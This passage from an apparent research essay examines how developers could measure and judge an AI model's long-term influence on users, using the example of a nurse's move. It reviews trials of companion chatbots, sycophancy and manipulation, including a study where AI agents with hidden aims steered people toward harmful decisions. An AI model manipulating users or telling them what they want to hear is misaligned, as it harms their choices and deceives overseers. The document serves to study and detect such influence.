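A developer could easily make this mistake with the nurse by giving the model her full record, including her exchanges with the assistant, while also stipulating that she never used the assistant. That premise is impossible given the record. The developer has to remove the exchanges and everything that depends on them, such as a text to her sister that quotes the assistant.

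The paper also considers merely improbable premises risky, partly because of numerical instability, and suggests that a safety system could reject questions whose premise has a probability below a small threshold. This limits how much indeterminacy a developer can remove by describing the other year in more detail. Specifying one even-odds event a week gives a premise with probability 2^−52, or about one in 4.5 quadrillion. A more exact description also makes it less likely that the model has learned anything reliable about that year.

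### Ways to ask an answerable question

One solution is for the developer to simulate many years without the assistant, ask the nurse at the end of each what she thinks of the real move, and keep the whole distribution of answers instead of seeking a single verdict. Averaging the answers would lose much of the benefit. Suppose verdicts run from 0 to 100, anything above 50 counts as approval, and the developer runs 100 simulated years for each of three nurses.

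| Nurse | Verdicts | Average | Years in which she approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 in every year | 54 | 100 |
| B | 90 in 55 years, 10 in 45 years | 54 | 55 |
| C | 60 in 70 years, 10 in 30 years | 45 | 70 |

A and B have the same average, but A always mildly approves, while B either strongly approves or strongly objects. As with Pettigrew's parents, C's average counts as disapproval even though she approves in most years. An assistant scored only on averages would have no reason to treat B more cautiously than A.

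The distribution doesn't give the clear yes or no that made the remedy attractive, so someone has to decide how much opposition is acceptable. It also doesn't show why the verdicts differ. B's split may mean that chance events would have decided her opinion, or that the simulator lacks information about what kind of person she is. In that case, one more question in January might have settled the matter. The developer can investigate by varying the year's events while holding the description of her fixed, and then varying the description while holding the events fixed.

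Narrower questions avoid much of the divergence. A developer could ask whether the nurse would have wanted the assistant to mention the higher rents in a particular conversation, rather than what she would think of her whole year. She would probably give the same answer in almost every version of the year, and she could give it without any experience of the new city. But as with a stepwise baseline, slow influence can go unnoticed when the answer to each small question is acceptable. Narrow questions also leave open whether the move was a good idea.

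The developer can also give the evaluator facts about the nurse's actual life, such as her new salary, her hours and how often she sees her sister. The January nurse can then respond to something definite, but she is less independent, because whoever selects the facts can influence her verdict. A list of facts also can't convey everything that matters, including much of what the nurse learned by living in the city. Shemmer argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want for someone is limited by what it could reliably tell her.

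The assistant may also have caused some of the facts, such as how much she dreaded her shifts by autumn. If the developer includes her dread, the evaluator may approve of the move for the same reason that made the real nurse's approval suspect. If the developer leaves it out and she would have dreaded those shifts even without the assistant, the evaluator misses one of the best reasons for going.

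## Can change caused by an AI be told apart from change that would have come anyway?

Whether to count the nurse's dread of her shifts as a reason for moving depends on how much of it the assistant caused, but a developer can observe only the total. If she rates her wish to leave in January and again in December, then

observed change = own drift + induced change + measurement error.

In the running example, own drift is 10 points and induced change is 26. Measurement error is the difference between her answer on the questionnaire and her settled view. Suppose she gave 37 in January, after a restful weekend, when her settled view was 40, and 80 in December, after a bad shift, when it was 76. The observed change is 43 points, of which 7 are error.

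Her two answers give one equation with three unknowns, so studying the answers more closely won't separate the unknowns. Researchers need to compare her with other people, and what they can learn depends on how they choose those people.

### What different comparisons measure

The simplest kind of study follows one group of users over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. That is as long as the period in the nurse's case, but the researchers did not randomly assign who used the chatbot or how much, so its effect is mixed with changes the users would have gone through anyway. The study also lost almost two thirds of its sample, and the researchers had to correct statistically for who dropped out.

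Measurement error doesn't always average out in such a study either. If nurses tend to start using an assistant after an unusually bad week, their first scores will be unusually high, and their next scores will be lower on average even if the assistant has no effect. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

A randomised comparison removes change that would have come anyway, because that change is the same on average in both groups. It also removes measurement error, unless the assistant affects how people answer.

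A *withdrawal experiment* starts with people who already use the system and has a random half of them stop. Write Y(a, b) for the nurse's wish to leave at the end of the year, where a is 1 if she used the assistant until mid-December and b is 1 if she used it in the last two weeks. The induced change that an evaluator cares about splits into two parts:

Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)] + [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)].

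The withdrawal experiment measures only the first bracket. The second is the effect of the earlier months of use that remains after she stops. If two weeks without the assistant would lower her from 76 to 74, the brackets are 2 and 24.

| Comparison | Result for nurses like her, without error | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The same nurses in January and December | 36 | Own drift and induced change together |
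| Random access from January | 26 | Average induced change |
| Random withdrawal for two weeks in December | 2 | The part of the induced change that fades in two weeks |

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day randomised trial run with OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, by text or with one of two voices. The researchers also assigned each person a type of topic. The personal group got daily prompts asking them, for example, to reflect on what they were most grateful for. The non-personal group got prompts on subjects such as how historical events shaped modern technology, and the open-ended group talked about whatever they liked. The analysis covers 981 people.

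*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used the same trial to study whom people would choose to talk to about personal issues. Participants answered on the first and last day and could choose both a chatbot and a human.

| Topics | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change in points | Change in choosing a human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
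| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

Choosing to confide in an AI rose by 12.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal group. Because topics were assigned at random, any change that would have happened anyway should be about the same in both groups. The difference is therefore good evidence that a month of personal conversations made people more willing to confide in an AI than a month of non-personal ones did.

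It doesn't show how much ChatGPT changed either group, because nobody in the trial went without it. Let d be own drift, p the change that personal conversations caused, and n the change that non-personal ones caused, and leave error aside. Then

d + p = 11.6 and d + n = −1.2.

These equations fix p − n at 12.8 but don't determine p, n or own drift individually. If non-personal conversations had no effect, personal ones added 12.8 points. If a month of talking about the history of technology lowered people's willingness to confide in a chatbot by 5 points, own drift was +3.8 and personal conversations added 7.8. If non-personal conversations built trust and so raised that willingness by 3 points, personal ones added 15.8.

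Fang and colleagues faced the same problem with their main outcomes. Across all conditions, participants ended the month slightly less lonely and also socialising slightly less with other people. The researchers warn that holidays or the time of year could explain both changes. People who began the month lonelier tended to have lower scores at the end, which the researchers note could be regression to the mean.

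Another concern is that the groups differed before any conversations, when 31.6% of the personal group chose AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. That gap is nearly as large as the effect, and chance alone would rarely produce it if the three groups were about the same size. Dropout is one possible cause. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis excluded some, including those who skipped too many daily tasks. People who disliked discussing their feelings with a machine may have been more likely to quit if they were in the personal group. Those who remained in that group would then have been keener on AI from the start, and perhaps easier to win over.

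Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting preference and still found that the odds of choosing AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group. The adjustment can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as openness to changing one's mind. But if the personal group's preference for AI had started high only by luck, it should have fallen back, and it rose instead.

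A group without a chatbot would have allowed the researchers to estimate d. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), some participants talked to the chatbot Replika while others played word games such as Wordle. Seasonal changes should affect both groups equally. But this design compares the chatbot with a daily word game, which may have effects of its own.

### Which partner moved people?

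Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. Each person recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or with another participant. They were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would prefer an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

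The study's counts suggest that this is weaker evidence than it seems for the idea that talking to an AI draws people towards AI. Before the conversation, about 67.7% of the people who went on to talk to an AI had chosen AI, as had 62.2% of those who went on to talk to a human. After it, the preference for AI had risen by about 2 points in the first group and fallen by about 17 in the second. Most of the gap may come from people warming to the human, whom they found much less judgemental than they had expected.

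The earlier question offered "another participant" and the later one "a human stranger", so the before-and-after figures are only roughly comparable. The change of wording may itself have made some people less likely to choose the human option. The 24.6-point difference between the randomised groups isn't affected, because both groups answered the same final question, but it can't show which partner changed people's answers. A developer who compares an assistant with a human adviser will have the same difficulty.

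### One session and a month of sessions

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the AI itself using a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers applied to the internal activity of a Llama model. Adding the vector made the model warmer and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. They used five settings. In one trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to a model every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to a setting and to either emotional or political topics.

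After the month, people with a relationship-seeking model differed from people with a relationship-avoiding one on several 100-point scales. They were about 6 points sadder when each week's conversations ended, 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. Most of the effects on attachment and future demand peaked at a moderately relationship-seeking setting. The researchers found no effect on emotional or social health. A month after a single session, the differences in interest in future companionship and belief in AI consciousness were only 1.3 and 0.9 points, and neither was clearly different from zero.

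These results fit the idea that influence builds up, as the nurse's half a point a week does, but they don't establish it. Kirk and colleagues did not randomise who had one session and who had a month of them, and they call that comparison non-causal. The month-long group also answered on the day of their last session, while the other group answered about a month after their only one. A single session might have had a sizeable effect that faded by then, and the effect of a month of sessions might fade as well.

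Random assignment also identifies only the combined effect of everything the treatment changed. In the researchers' tests, turning up the steering raised the model's sycophancy scores from 36.9% to 88.6%, over a range slightly wider than the trials used. Some of the apparent effect of warmth may therefore be an effect of agreement.

### Taking people off a system

Developers could learn how AI affects existing users by having some of them stop using it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States and had them give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. A browser extension blocked the main AI sites. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, who also saw more people in person. Two weeks after everyone could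 use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

The participants knew which group they were in, and all had agreed to give up AI in exchange for payment. Dropout was uneven, with 86% of the fourteen-day group and 74% of the one-day group finishing the main study, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Still, the experiment is a useful check on the 28-day trial. Loneliness fell when people stopped using AI, but it had also fallen in the trial, where everyone used ChatGPT. These findings conflict only if ChatGPT caused the fall in the trial, which the trial could not establish.

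Withdrawal can also miss a large effect. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) studied 4,965 American users of the social network X in 2023, when users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The study randomly assigned people to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, so some switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they had.

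Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, against 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching it off changed the same overall measure by only 0.02 standard deviations, not distinguishable from zero. Someone who ran only the second experiment would have concluded that the algorithm had no influence on these views.

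Gauthier and colleagues found a likely explanation in the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed users more posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those activists, so the posts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. Even the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who never switched. But people had chosen their original feed themselves, so the researchers can't rule out that those who had opted out of the algorithm react to it more strongly.

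They also point to earlier experiments on other platforms. During the 2020 American election, replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones had no detectable effect on political attitudes. In 2018, leaving Facebook did reduce polarisation. This pattern is consistent with much of the influence coming from the accounts people follow, since people who leave the platform also stop seeing those accounts, though the two experiments took place in different years.

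The assistant could have similar lasting effects on the nurse. It might have pointed her to an online group for nurses leaving the profession, or she might have got out of the habit of ringing her sister. Two weeks without the assistant would change neither. Stopping can also change behaviour. Some of Zhao and colleagues' participants deliberately sought out company during the break, which someone who had never used AI would have had no special reason to do. Y(1, 0) can therefore be higher or lower than Y(0, 0), and we can't tell which from a withdrawal experiment alone.

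Experiments that introduce people to AI avoid this problem, but they can study only new users. Zhao and colleagues expect these experiments to become harder to run as fewer people are left who don't use AI. This shortage of comparable people is already a problem for simulators. If it worsens, researchers may have to rely on experiments that take AI away from users, even though these are poor at detecting lasting influence.

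### From an average to one nurse

Even a perfect randomised trial gives only averages. In the five-minute experiments, 70.1% of people chose AI after talking to an AI, and 45.5% did so after talking to a human. These results could mean that 24.6% of people would choose AI only after talking to an AI, and nobody would choose it only after talking to a human. They would also fit if those shares were 54.5% and 29.9%, or anything in between with the same 24.6-point difference.

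If a person talked to an AI and then chose AI, the chance that she would have chosen a human after talking to a human instead is between 35% (24.6/70.1) and 78% (54.5/70.1). Recruiting more participants would not narrow this range, because each participant can have only one of the two conversations first. Details about her might narrow it, if people like her responded more uniformly.

Tracking individuals closely doesn't show whose change the AI caused. Kirk and colleagues tracked how much each participant liked the AI over the month and how sad they felt when the week's conversations ended. For 23.0% of them, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a signal of dependency. That figure includes people who would have shown the same pattern with any of the models. The researchers estimate that relationship-seeking AI added one person with this pattern for every 23 exposed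 to it. Their figures imply that about 25 in 100 users of a relationship-seeking model would show it, compared with about 21 in 100 users of a relationship-avoiding one, but nobody can identify the extra four.

Doctors sometimes learn how one patient responds to a drug by giving it in some periods and not others, chosen at random, and comparing the results. This works if the drug wears off before the next period begins. The loneliness results suggest that the effects of two weeks without AI can last at least another two weeks, so alternating weeks with and without the assistant would mix the effects of one week with those of the next.

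### Influence through other people

A randomised comparison also depends on the AI not affecting the people who don't have it. Suppose half the nurses on a ward get the assistant and tell their colleagues about better jobs elsewhere, which raises the colleagues' wish to leave by 6 points. The nurses with the assistant end the year at 76, as before, but those without it end at 56 instead of 50. The trial would show an effect of 20 points when the true effect is 26. It would also overstate own drift, because the colleagues' 6-point rise would look like change that would have come anyway.

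This indirect influence is called *spillover*, and the withdrawal experiment shows one way it could happen. When the fourteen-day group described how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the responses mentioned turning to other people for help or conversation they would otherwise have sought from AI. Those requests took up friends' and colleagues' time. Most of the friends could presumably still use AI, so some of their advice may have come from a chatbot. If everyone had given up AI at once, people would have needed one another more, and loneliness might have fallen further than it did.

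Researchers can reduce spillover by giving the assistant to whole wards or hospitals and comparing them with others without it. But nurses on the same ward resemble one another and share a manager, so a trial with 20 wards of 30 nurses provides much less information than one with 600 unconnected nurses. Assigning whole wards or hospitals also wouldn't stop influence that travels between hospitals through friends, newspapers or the internet.

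### When the rating scale moves

Someone's answers can also change because she has started to use the scale differently. In January, the nurse might rate her working conditions 6 out of 10, comparing them with those at her previous hospital. By December, after the assistant has described hospitals with gentler rotas, she might rate the same conditions 4. Researchers call this change in people's standards *response shift*. It is measurement error if the developer wants to know whether her conditions got worse, but it may be what the developer needs to measure to learn how the assistant affected her judgement.

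In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, each participant used the same model at the same setting for 20 sessions, yet their ratings changed. Ratings of how engaging the model was fell by 0.17 points a session for warm, relationship-seeking models and rose by 0.19 for formal, relationship-avoiding ones, so the warm models' initial lead of 11 points shrank to about 4. People may have tired of the warm models and come to enjoy the formal ones, or their idea of an engaging AI may have changed. It isn't possible to tell from the ratings which happened, and probably both did. Either way, a developer who trained on first impressions would overestimate how much people like a warm model after a month.

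Randomisation removes response shift only if the shift is equal in both groups, and an AI that changes people's standards makes it unequal. To check for this, a developer could have everyone rate the same written description of another nurse's job in January and in December. If our nurse gives that job 7 in January and 5 in December, her standards have probably risen by about two points. The developer could subtract this shift from the change in her rating of her own job. This correction assumes that she judges the other nurse's job by the same standards as her own.

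### Causing a change and causing harm

Even a trial that avoided all these problems would not show whether the change was bad, unless the researchers had decided in advance which outcomes were bad. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical decisions with one option that the researchers had designated as best and three as harmful. In emotional scenarios, such as resolving a conflict, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases after talking to an AI with a hidden aim, and in 12.8% after talking to a neutral one. More than 86% found each agent helpful. The researchers could identify a harm as well as a cause only because they had designated a best option in every scenario, which nobody can do for a year of the nurse's life.

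An alternative is to compare an AI's influence with a kind of influence that people already accept. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses the *deliberative poll* for this comparison. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their views and give them balanced information. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, then give their views again. People who disagree about a policy may still agree that this is a fair way to change one's mind about it.

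The researchers had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six language models. Three quarters discussed a political topic from one of four earlier deliberative polls, covering 65 policy proposals in all, and the rest talked about travel. The travel group makes the cause clearer than it was in the 28-day trial, because it separates the effect of discussing an issue with an AI from the effect of using a chatbot at all. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after people discussed them with an AI, but the researchers found no such relationship in the travel group.

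By that measure, the models' influence looks healthy, but the spread of views in the same experiment is less reassuring. Deliberation had brought people's views closer together, reducing the standard deviation by 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. After conversations with AI, the standard deviation rose by about 0.1, although the increase was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Deliberation had also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, but the AI conversations did not. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but their experiment didn't test this.

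So the same well-identified effect resembles deliberation in the average direction it moves opinions but differs in how it changes their spread. Which of these matters more is a question about values that a larger trial would not answer. The researchers don't treat the polls as definitive, and they warn against training models to match them. They point out that an AI might be right to move people the other way if it gave them better information, and that two processes can shift opinion in the same direction by very different means.

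The results for confiding in AI are just as ambiguous. A rise of 12.8 points could mean that people found a useful source of support or that they began to give up on their friends, and the drop in choosing a human is consistent with both. For political proposals, researchers at least have a record of what people concluded after a process many would call fair. No such record exists for the nurse's move. To create one, a developer would have to find people the assistant had not influenced and ask them to consider her year.

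## Can people who took no part judge a long interaction?

A developer who finds such people must then decide what to show them. The evidence from the nurse's year consists of payslips, two tenancy agreements, 1,560 exchanges with the assistant and her own memories. No held-out evaluator can take in all of it, and each kind is incomplete.

| What the judge sees | What it leaves out | Who shaped it |
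|---|---|---|
| The outcome, such as her new job, pay and rent | Why she moved and how she felt about it | The nurse, partly on the assistant's advice |
| A summary of the year | Whatever its writer thought unimportant | Its writer, which may be an AI |
| The transcript | Events outside the chat, aims she never stated, options nobody raised | The nurse and the assistant |
| The nurse's own account | What she forgot or never noticed | The nurse, after a year of influence |

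Options that nobody raised are especially hard for a judge to notice. Suppose the nurse could have transferred to a day ward in the same hospital, but neither she nor the assistant thought of it. Every exchange might still look honest and sensible. A judge who doesn't know the hospital would compare the move only with staying on nights.

### Advice that looks safe until the judge knows the person

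Many evaluations show the judge a single conversation, which leaves out everything the user revealed in earlier ones. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, measured how much a judge's verdict depends on knowing the user. They had three AI models answer general questions about health and money, and asked professionals in those fields to write profiles of people with low, medium and high vulnerability. A language model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once with a profile and once without. For highly vulnerable people, adding the profile lowered the rating from 5 (safe) to 3 (somewhat unsafe). For people with low vulnerability, the rating stayed the same or rose slightly.

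Because users might mention the important facts themselves, the researchers added up to five personal facts to each question. They chose either the facts that professionals considered most relevant or those that users said they would be most likely to disclose. Neither choice fully closed the gap between the two ratings.

Those users were invented, but real conversations show a similar pattern. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For 5,657 health conversations, they could build a profile from what the user had written in earlier conversations. A language model rated the advice with and without this profile. About a quarter of the conversations rated low-risk without the profile were rated high-risk with it. Ratings of fitness advice changed most, with the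 high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points, since heavy lifting that is harmless for most people is dangerous for some who have had surgery.

Some ratings would have changed if the model had rated the same conversation twice, but chance alone would not explain why about three times as many scores fell as rose. A judge with a list of someone's illnesses may also look harder for danger, and the study had no record of whether the advice hurt anyone. Even so, the results suggest that missing context can bias a judge toward seeing advice as safer than it is. A held-out evaluator who read only the nurse's November conversations might approve of the plan to live alone, not knowing that she had written in February about how badly she coped the last time.

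### How well outside judges agree

Judges given the same material may still reach different verdicts. For *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) collected 1,053 annotations of 200 conversations in which one person recommended films to another. Crowd workers read each conversation from the point of view of the person seeking a film, then scored it on 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport.

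The researchers split the variation in scores into three parts: real differences between dialogues (σ²_d), differences in how strict the raters were (σ²_r), and everything else (σ²_e). The reliability of a single rating is

R = σ²_d / (σ²_d + σ²_r + σ²_e).

It ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for satisfaction and accuracy. So even for the most reliable qualities, only 30% of the variation in scores came from the conversations themselves. Averaging k ratings raises the reliability to

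R_k = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With about five raters per conversation, the reliability of the ratings ranged from 0.41 to 0.69. By this formula, reaching 0.75, the paper's threshold for good reliability, would take 7 raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 21 hours to read the nurse's transcript. Seven readers would need 146 hours in total and 22 would need 458, even if a year of conversation were as easy to rate as a chat about films.

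Many of the 18 scores also rose and fell together. Satisfaction, trust, willingness to use the system and willingness to buy formed one tight group, and accuracy, usefulness and ease of use belonged to another. Müller and colleagues call this a *halo effect*, in which a general impression determines many supposedly separate scores. Similarly, a judge who likes what they hear about the nurse's new life might rate the assistant as more honest than it was.

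High agreement would not have shown that the raters were right about the person seeking a film, because five people can misread someone in the same way. The conversations were also short and between two humans, so they can't show how well outsiders judge a year-long interaction with an AI.

*How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) compared outsiders' ratings with those of the people who took part. Users held conversations of about 20 messages with an AI and rated how much they liked each one. Three outsiders then rated 96 of these conversations as if they had been the user. The correlation between the user's rating and the outsiders' average was 0.35 for conversations about factual topics and 0.14, not clearly different from zero, for conversations about emotional experiences. One user, who was excited about moving out west, gave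 the conversation 1 out of 5, while the outsiders gave it an average of 3.67.

The outsiders also disagreed with one another, which lowers the correlation, so the underlying link may be stronger. But part of the problem is that outsiders have to guess what the user wanted. *GrowLoop* (2026) gives the example of someone about to be late on their third day at work because of subway maintenance. One annotator thought the person only needed reassurance that this was an acceptable excuse, while another praised the reply's thorough advice. Both views are reasonable, and reading more carefully would not show which one is right about that person.

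Outsiders also find it hard to agree on whether one speaker is manipulating another, the judgment a counterfactual evaluation most depends on. For *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), paid annotators checked an automated scorer's findings about persuasion, deception and coercion in conversations between AI agents. Two annotators rated 53 of the transcripts. They agreed on 68% of the questions in one part and 76% in the other, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27 and 0.14 respectively. Annotators also rejected about a third of the findings labelled as manipulation, against about a fifth for most other techniques. People may find manipulation easier to recognise when the target is human, but they would also need to know what that person believed beforehand.

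### When participants and observers disagree

Shi and colleagues found that, on most measures, AI support seemed better than human support only to people who had chosen an AI. Participants chose an AI or a human for a five-minute emotional conversation, and chance decided whether they got their choice. Among those who chose an AI, people who got one found the conversation more empathetic, enjoyable and satisfying than people who got a human. Among those who chose a human, people who got an AI were somewhat more satisfied than people who got a human, but otherwise rated the conversation no better.

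The AI's replies did not seem to explain this difference. A language model coded how empathetic the replies were, and its ratings did not differ between people who had wanted an AI and those who had not (p = 0.98). An observer who scored only the empathy in the text would therefore have scored both groups' conversations about the same and missed the difference in how people experienced them.

The replies could still have differed in ways the coding didn't capture. The researchers also randomised people's partners but not their preferences, so people who chose an AI may differ in other ways from those who chose a human. But if the preference itself matters, it is a problem for held-out evaluation, because nurses who avoid AI are the least likely to have been influenced by an assistant but may also undervalue the support our nurse got from hers.

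Garg, Fu and colleagues (2026) found a different mismatch in *AI Companions for Young Adult Caregivers*, a study of a chatbot for young people who look after a sick relative or friend. They trained a model called Carebot and compared it with the untrained version. Carebot did better on three of five automated measures of similarity to reference answers. A language model preferred Carebot's replies in 39 (85%) of the 46 pairs where it gave a consistent verdict. Human experts also preferred Carebot's replies and described them as warmer.

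The researchers then had 90 young people use one version or the other. The outside judges had clearly preferred Carebot, but the users' average ratings were almost identical, at 7.38 out of 10 for Carebot and 7.44 for the untrained version. 49% of Carebot's users found it too practical, compared with 13% of the other group, while 47% of the untrained version's users found it too emotional.

Part of the explanation is specific to this study. The language model that favoured Carebot had also written Carebot's training conversations, and a second judge model split 14 pairs to 14. The researchers assigned users by time slot rather than at random, and about 70% of the untrained version's users had caring duties, compared with about half of Carebot's. But neither problem explains why the human experts misjudged how users would react.

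Garg and colleagues suggest that the experts and judge models read single replies to other people's messages, while users judged whole conversations about their own lives. They cite two earlier studies that fit this explanation. Clinicians who read patients' questions found a chatbot's answers more empathetic than doctors', while people who took part in conversations found chatbots less empathetic than human partners.

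When a participant and an observer disagree, whom to trust depends on the question. If the nurse felt lonely while talking to the assistant, an observer who found its replies warm has not shown that she was wrong. But if she thought its comparison of rents was thorough and an observer finds that it left out half the city, the observer is right. Her approval of the move is harder to classify because it depends both on how her life feels to her and on beliefs that the assistant may have shaped.

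### Verdicts from a crowd of strangers

Some researchers have compared chatbots' advice with the verdicts of large groups of strangers. In the Reddit community r/AmItheAsshole, people describe a conflict from their own lives and other users decide who was in the wrong. The posts used in one survey for *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) had at least 50 judgments each, and most had more than 100.

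An experiment on AI flattery in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used four posts about everyday disputes, such as conflicts with extended family or over household responsibilities. In each case, the community's top comment blamed the poster but GPT-4o did not. Because the researchers picked the posts for this disagreement, they can't show how often a chatbot is too lenient. But they do show how outside verdicts can reveal advice that pleases the user but that most uninvolved people would reject.

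The community still hears only the writer's side. If our nurse asked strangers whether her manager had treated her badly, and the assistant had spent months describing him as a bully, her post would probably repeat that description. A hundred strangers who had never used the assistant could then all reach its conclusion. Adding more strangers would reduce random disagreement but would not correct the account they all relied on.

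Members of the community can at least decline to take sides. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) lists their five possible verdicts, including "Not Enough Info" for cases where the writer has left out a decisive detail. A held-out evaluator who has to rate the nurse's year from 0 to 100 may give 50 because they can't tell, but the score would look like a lukewarm opinion.

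### Better informed and less independent

Over a long interaction, the AI writes or influences much of the context that one would naturally give an ill-informed judge. Suppose a developer asks three nurses who have never used the assistant to judge our nurse's move.

The first judge sees only records from January and December. They show that the nurse earns slightly more, pays much higher rent, works fewer nights and lives three hours from her sister. This judge thinks the move was a mistake. The assistant did not write these records, but they don't show how badly the nurse was coping with night shifts.

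The second judge also reads the nurse's own account, where she says she had come to dread her shifts and now sleeps properly. This judge approves, although the assistant may have caused some of that dread.

The third judge reads all this and the full transcript. She learns what the nurse wanted in January and how the nurse's reasons developed. She also spends 21 hours reading about bad shifts and the assistant's interpretation of each one, and she approves more strongly than the second judge.

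Some invented numbers make the trade-off clearer. Suppose that missing information makes a verdict wrong by a typical amount s, in a direction that varies from user to user, and that influence moves every verdict by an amount b in the same direction. When a judge's verdicts are averaged over n users, the typical error is

√(b² + s²/n).

| Judge | Error from missing information (s) | Error from influence (b) | Typical error for one user | Typical error averaged over 100 users |
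|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records only | 25 | 0 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Records and her account | 15 | 8 | 17 | 8.1 |
| Records, account and transcript | 5 | 20 | 21 | 20 |

With these figures, the second judge is best for assessing one nurse. The developer should prefer the first for finding out how an assistant affects users in general, because errors from missing information cancel out over many users and errors from influence don't. But the results from Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that missing information can also push verdicts in one direction. If it moved all the first judge's verdicts ten points the same way, her average would be about ten points off, and the second judge would be better both for assessing one nurse and for assessing users in general.

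The 20-point error for the third judge is a guess, and the true error could be much smaller. The transcript that might persuade her is also the best evidence of how the assistant persuaded the nurse. The judge might notice that the assistant brought up leaving after 40 bad shifts and never asked about a good one. A judge who looks for such patterns may be harder to sway than one who reads to understand why the nurse was persuaded.

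More material doesn't always help a judge, either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested what a language model needs to see in order to find errors in another model's output. Seeing the source the output was based on helped a great deal. But when the judge saw a correct summary of a news article alongside the article itself, it lost 82% of the precision it had gained from the article. A plausible but wrong document also increased false alarms. Finding factual errors is much simpler than judging a year of interaction, but the result is a good reason to be wary of giving judges a summary alongside the original record.

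Even relevant context can distort a verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), researchers gave their strongest judge model the policy that an agent was supposed to follow. The judge became too strict, and one measure of its accuracy fell by 0.156, to 0.580. A model's own history with a user can have the opposite effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that this history often makes models more inclined to agree with the user. The researchers in that study shortened posts from r/AmItheAsshole to at most 100 words and removed any sign of whether the writers thought they were in the right, which takes away an obvious cue for a sycophantic judge. In the nurse's case, however, her opinion of the move is part of what the judge has to assess.

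### What outsiders judge well

Outsiders can be very reliable when the question is clear. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied replies that comfort a user without providing the help they asked for. In one example, someone who has just lost their job and has two months of savings asks what to do first. A good reply might explain how to claim unemployment benefits and work out how long the money will last, while a poor one tells them to take their time and reach out to friends.

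Raters applied a *deletion test*, in which they mentally removed every purely supportive sentence and judged whether a useful answer remained. Two people who had not designed the test scored 191 replies. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.79 on how far comfort had displaced help and 0.89 on whether the reply advanced the user's goal.

These figures differ greatly from the reliability of the film ratings, though the two are not directly comparable. Ariel and Laban gave their raters a stated goal, a single reply and a precise question. Outsiders could answer similar questions about parts of the nurse's year, such as whether the assistant gave her the costs when she asked for them. They could also check whether the rents were correct and whether her licence was valid in the new city. The method works less well for the year as a whole.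 By November the nurse is asking for help to leave quickly, and raters would score the assistant's replies against that goal, which the assistant may have influenced.

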